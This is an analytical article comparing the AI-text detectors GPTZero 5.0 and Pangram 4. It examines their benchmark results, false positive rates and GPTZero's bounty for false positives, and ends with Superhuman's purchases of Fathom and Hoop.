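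There is also some new evidence on African writers. The researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty ran detectors on 187 books by African and diaspora authors, published between 2000 and 2026. According to GPTZero, its detector rated every book 0.0% AI. Pangram rated only one above 1%. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a similar test by the blogger Cremieux, in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. These authors had editors, unlike most students, so the results may not apply to student writing.

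### The comparison with Pangram 4

GPTZero claims that version 5.0 was the most accurate detector on 9 of 11 major benchmarks and beat Pangram 4. Napier's comparison of the two gives it eight leads and three ties:

| Test | What it measures | GPTZero 5.0b | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sem-Detect | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 100% | 95.50% |
| DetectRL | Average F1 score | 97.34% | 95.30% |
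| AI in peer review | Recall on reviews from a basic prompt | 99.82% | 97.80% |
| Epoch AI | Recall | 98.82% | 97.14% |
| Academic abstracts | Share of reworked or newly written abstracts caught | 97.06% | 96.40% |
| GEDE | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 95.57% | 94.94% |
| GRiD | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 99.93% | 99.63% |
| MELD | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 100% | 99.99% |
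| University of Chicago, VUB and Russell | Recall, under different conditions | 100% | 100% |

Napier writes that GPTZero scored higher on every measure, but three were ties. The count of nine may come from a comparison that included other detectors or used other measures. Outside researchers supplied the texts, but GPTZero published the comparison and chose one measure from each benchmark. Four of its eight leads are smaller than one percentage point, and on MELD the gap is 1 text in 10,000.

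The F1 score on DetectRL combines recall with precision, which is the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that caught about 95% of the AI texts and never flagged a human one would have an F1 score of roughly 97.3%. So would a detector that caught every AI text but was wrong in about 1 flag in 20. The F1 score doesn't distinguish between the two, though a teacher would much prefer the first.

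More seriously, several of these tests don't use the threshold behind GPTZero's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 50,000 human essays. GEDE, GRiD and MELD allowed each detector to flag 1% of human texts, which is 500 times that rate, and Sem-Detect allowed 0.1%, which is 50 times. These results therefore can't show how much AI text GPTZero catches at its advertised rate.

The result on academic abstracts matters most to people who use AI for editing. The texts appear to come from the August 2026 study in which an earlier version of GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of human abstracts that Gemini had reworked. Version 5.0b caught 97% of the reworked and newly written abstracts combined. If the test had equal numbers of each, it must have caught at least 94% of the reworked ones. A student who asks a chatbot to improve a finished essay may therefore be much more likely to be flagged than before,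 though Napier doesn't specify whether "mixed" verdicts counted as detections.

Pangram also publishes low false positive rates. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, on a software vendor's blog, gives Pangram's own figure as 1 in 24,000 documents. Napier gives both 1 in 10,000 and 0.004% in the same sentence, although 0.004% is 1 in 25,000. GPTZero's rate of 1 in 50,000 is about half Pangram's 1 in 24,000, but it covers only longer texts. Whitcomb, citing Pangram's technical report, puts Pangram's rate on texts of 50 to 99 words at about 1 in 5,000. GPTZero's rate on short texts must be worse than its overall 1 in 4,000, so Pangram seems to do better on them, if the two companies tested comparable writing.

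Pangram also measured how often it labels human writing as fully AI-generated after Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini has edited it. On student writing, the rate was 0.01%, down from 0.18% in the previous version, according to eesel AI. Napier gives no matching figure for GPTZero, even though Superhuman now owns both GPTZero and Grammarly and has plenty of Grammarly-edited text to test.

Napier concedes that Pangram does better in languages other than English. GPTZero now says it "fully supports" five languages, while Superhuman advertised a false positive rate below 1% for 20. Adam and Cui had already recorded a "mixed" label in version 3.2, but Napier describes Pangram's output as a choice between "AI" and "human".

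GPTZero cites Whitcomb's post as outside evidence that it is more accurate than Pangram on edited writing. Whitcomb published the post on 29 October, six days before version 5.0b came out, so he can't have tested the new detector. He spends much of the post defending Pangram, and quotes a study in which Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram found no AI text in fully human papers, while GPTZero had a small false positive rate. His comparison with Pangram 4 was also soon out of date, since researchers were publishing results for Pangram 4.1 by 1 December.

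### Cash for false positives

Along with version 5.0, GPTZero offered money to anyone who could catch it labelling human writing as AI.

| Rule | The $1,000 prize | The $100 prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | The first person with a valid claim | Everyone whose example GPTZero accepts |
| Length | At least 750 consecutive words | At least 300 words |
| Proof | Evidence that the unmodified text existed by 2020, such as an archived webpage, a book or a Google Doc with its writing history | A link to the published text |
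| Score | 75% AI or more | 75% AI or more |

"Mixed" results don't count. The rules also exclude machine translation, repeated phrases, text from early language models and other trick passages. The US Constitution, which the first version of GPTZero wrongly labelled as AI-written in 2023, would meet the rules on length and date.

Asking for proof makes sense because complaints about detectors are often hard to check. Whitcomb describes an academic who wrote on X that Pangram had scored papers from 2016 and earlier as entirely AI. Other users eventually traced the complaint to an abstract of about 200 words, which Whitcomb suggests was much more recent. The abstract would also have been too short for either of GPTZero's prizes.

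The proof rules favour writing that GPTZero could have trained on, since developers collect old webpages and books as examples of human text. An unpublished school essay would be a harder test, but it can't qualify for the $100, and it can qualify for the $1,000 only if its author wrote 750 words in Google Docs by 2020 and kept the version history.

The bounty's score rule counts fewer errors than GPTZero's own research does. Adam and Cui treat every "mixed" verdict as AI when they calculate a false positive rate, but the bounty doesn't pay for "mixed" verdicts. In the study of admissions essays, counting them raised the false positive rate of an earlier version of the detector about tenfold. A similar increase would turn a rate of 1 in 50,000 into 1 in 5,000. Students whose teachers treat "mixed" as proof of cheating would face the higher rate.

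A winning claim wouldn't show that GPTZero's figure is false. Even at exactly 1 error in 50,000 texts, anyone who searches a large enough archive should expect to find some:

| Human texts searched | Errors expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,402 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 150,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | almost certain |

GPTZero doesn't ask people how many texts they searched, so the number of prizes it pays can't be used to calculate an error rate. Ten errors among a million essays would fit the claim, but ten among 50,000 would be strong evidence against it. An unclaimed prize is just as hard to interpret, because very few people may have looked for errors.

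The prize money may not attract many large searches for false positives. If each scan cost one cent, a hypothetical price, finding one at the advertised error rate would take 50,000 scans on average and cost $500, five times the smaller prize. Free credits could change that, and GPTZero offers them to researchers who apply. A researcher who scanned 150,000 old essays and published every result, including those for essays that weren't flagged, would provide a much better test than the bounty.

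GPTZero's announcement of the bounty names no winner, and there seems to be no news report of a payment. The company says it wants false positives made public so that it can improve the detector. If it trains on the examples people send in, the next version may classify those texts correctly without being much better on similar ones.

### Fathom and Hoop

Superhuman kept buying companies after GPTZero. In September it bought Fathom, which makes notes of meetings, and in December it bought Hoop, a New York start-up with an AI task manager. Three early executives of Trello, a tool for organising projects, founded Hoop in 2022 and raised $5 million. Hoop's software found commitments that a customer had made in emails, Slack messages and meetings, and turned them into a to-do list.

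Hoop's customers liked it, but it didn't succeed as a standalone business. AlleyWatch reports that new users didn't get into the habit of opening it every day and that analysing every message was expensive. Changes to other companies' platforms also cut off much of Hoop's access to Slack. The founders gave up the separate product, and their team will build Superhuman Tasks. Superhuman didn't disclose how much it paid for Hoop.

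The Rows product also closed, while its team stayed. GPTZero was in a much stronger position, with $30 million a year in subscriptions that Superhuman would risk losing by shutting it down. Like Hoop, GPTZero wanted to reach the 40 million users Superhuman still says it has.

Superhuman Tasks is designed to collect commitments from Superhuman Mail, Grammarly, Fathom's meeting notes and other places. Users will be able to ask Superhuman Go to carry out some of them. When a task involves writing, Superhuman's own software will produce more of the text that GPTZero is meant to identify. For now, customers can only join a waiting list for Tasks.

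AlleyWatch names Rahul Vohra, who co-founded the email app, as Superhuman's chief executive. Mehrotra held that post in June. Either the company has changed leaders since, or AlleyWatch has confused it with the app, as some reporters did when Superhuman announced the GPTZero deal.
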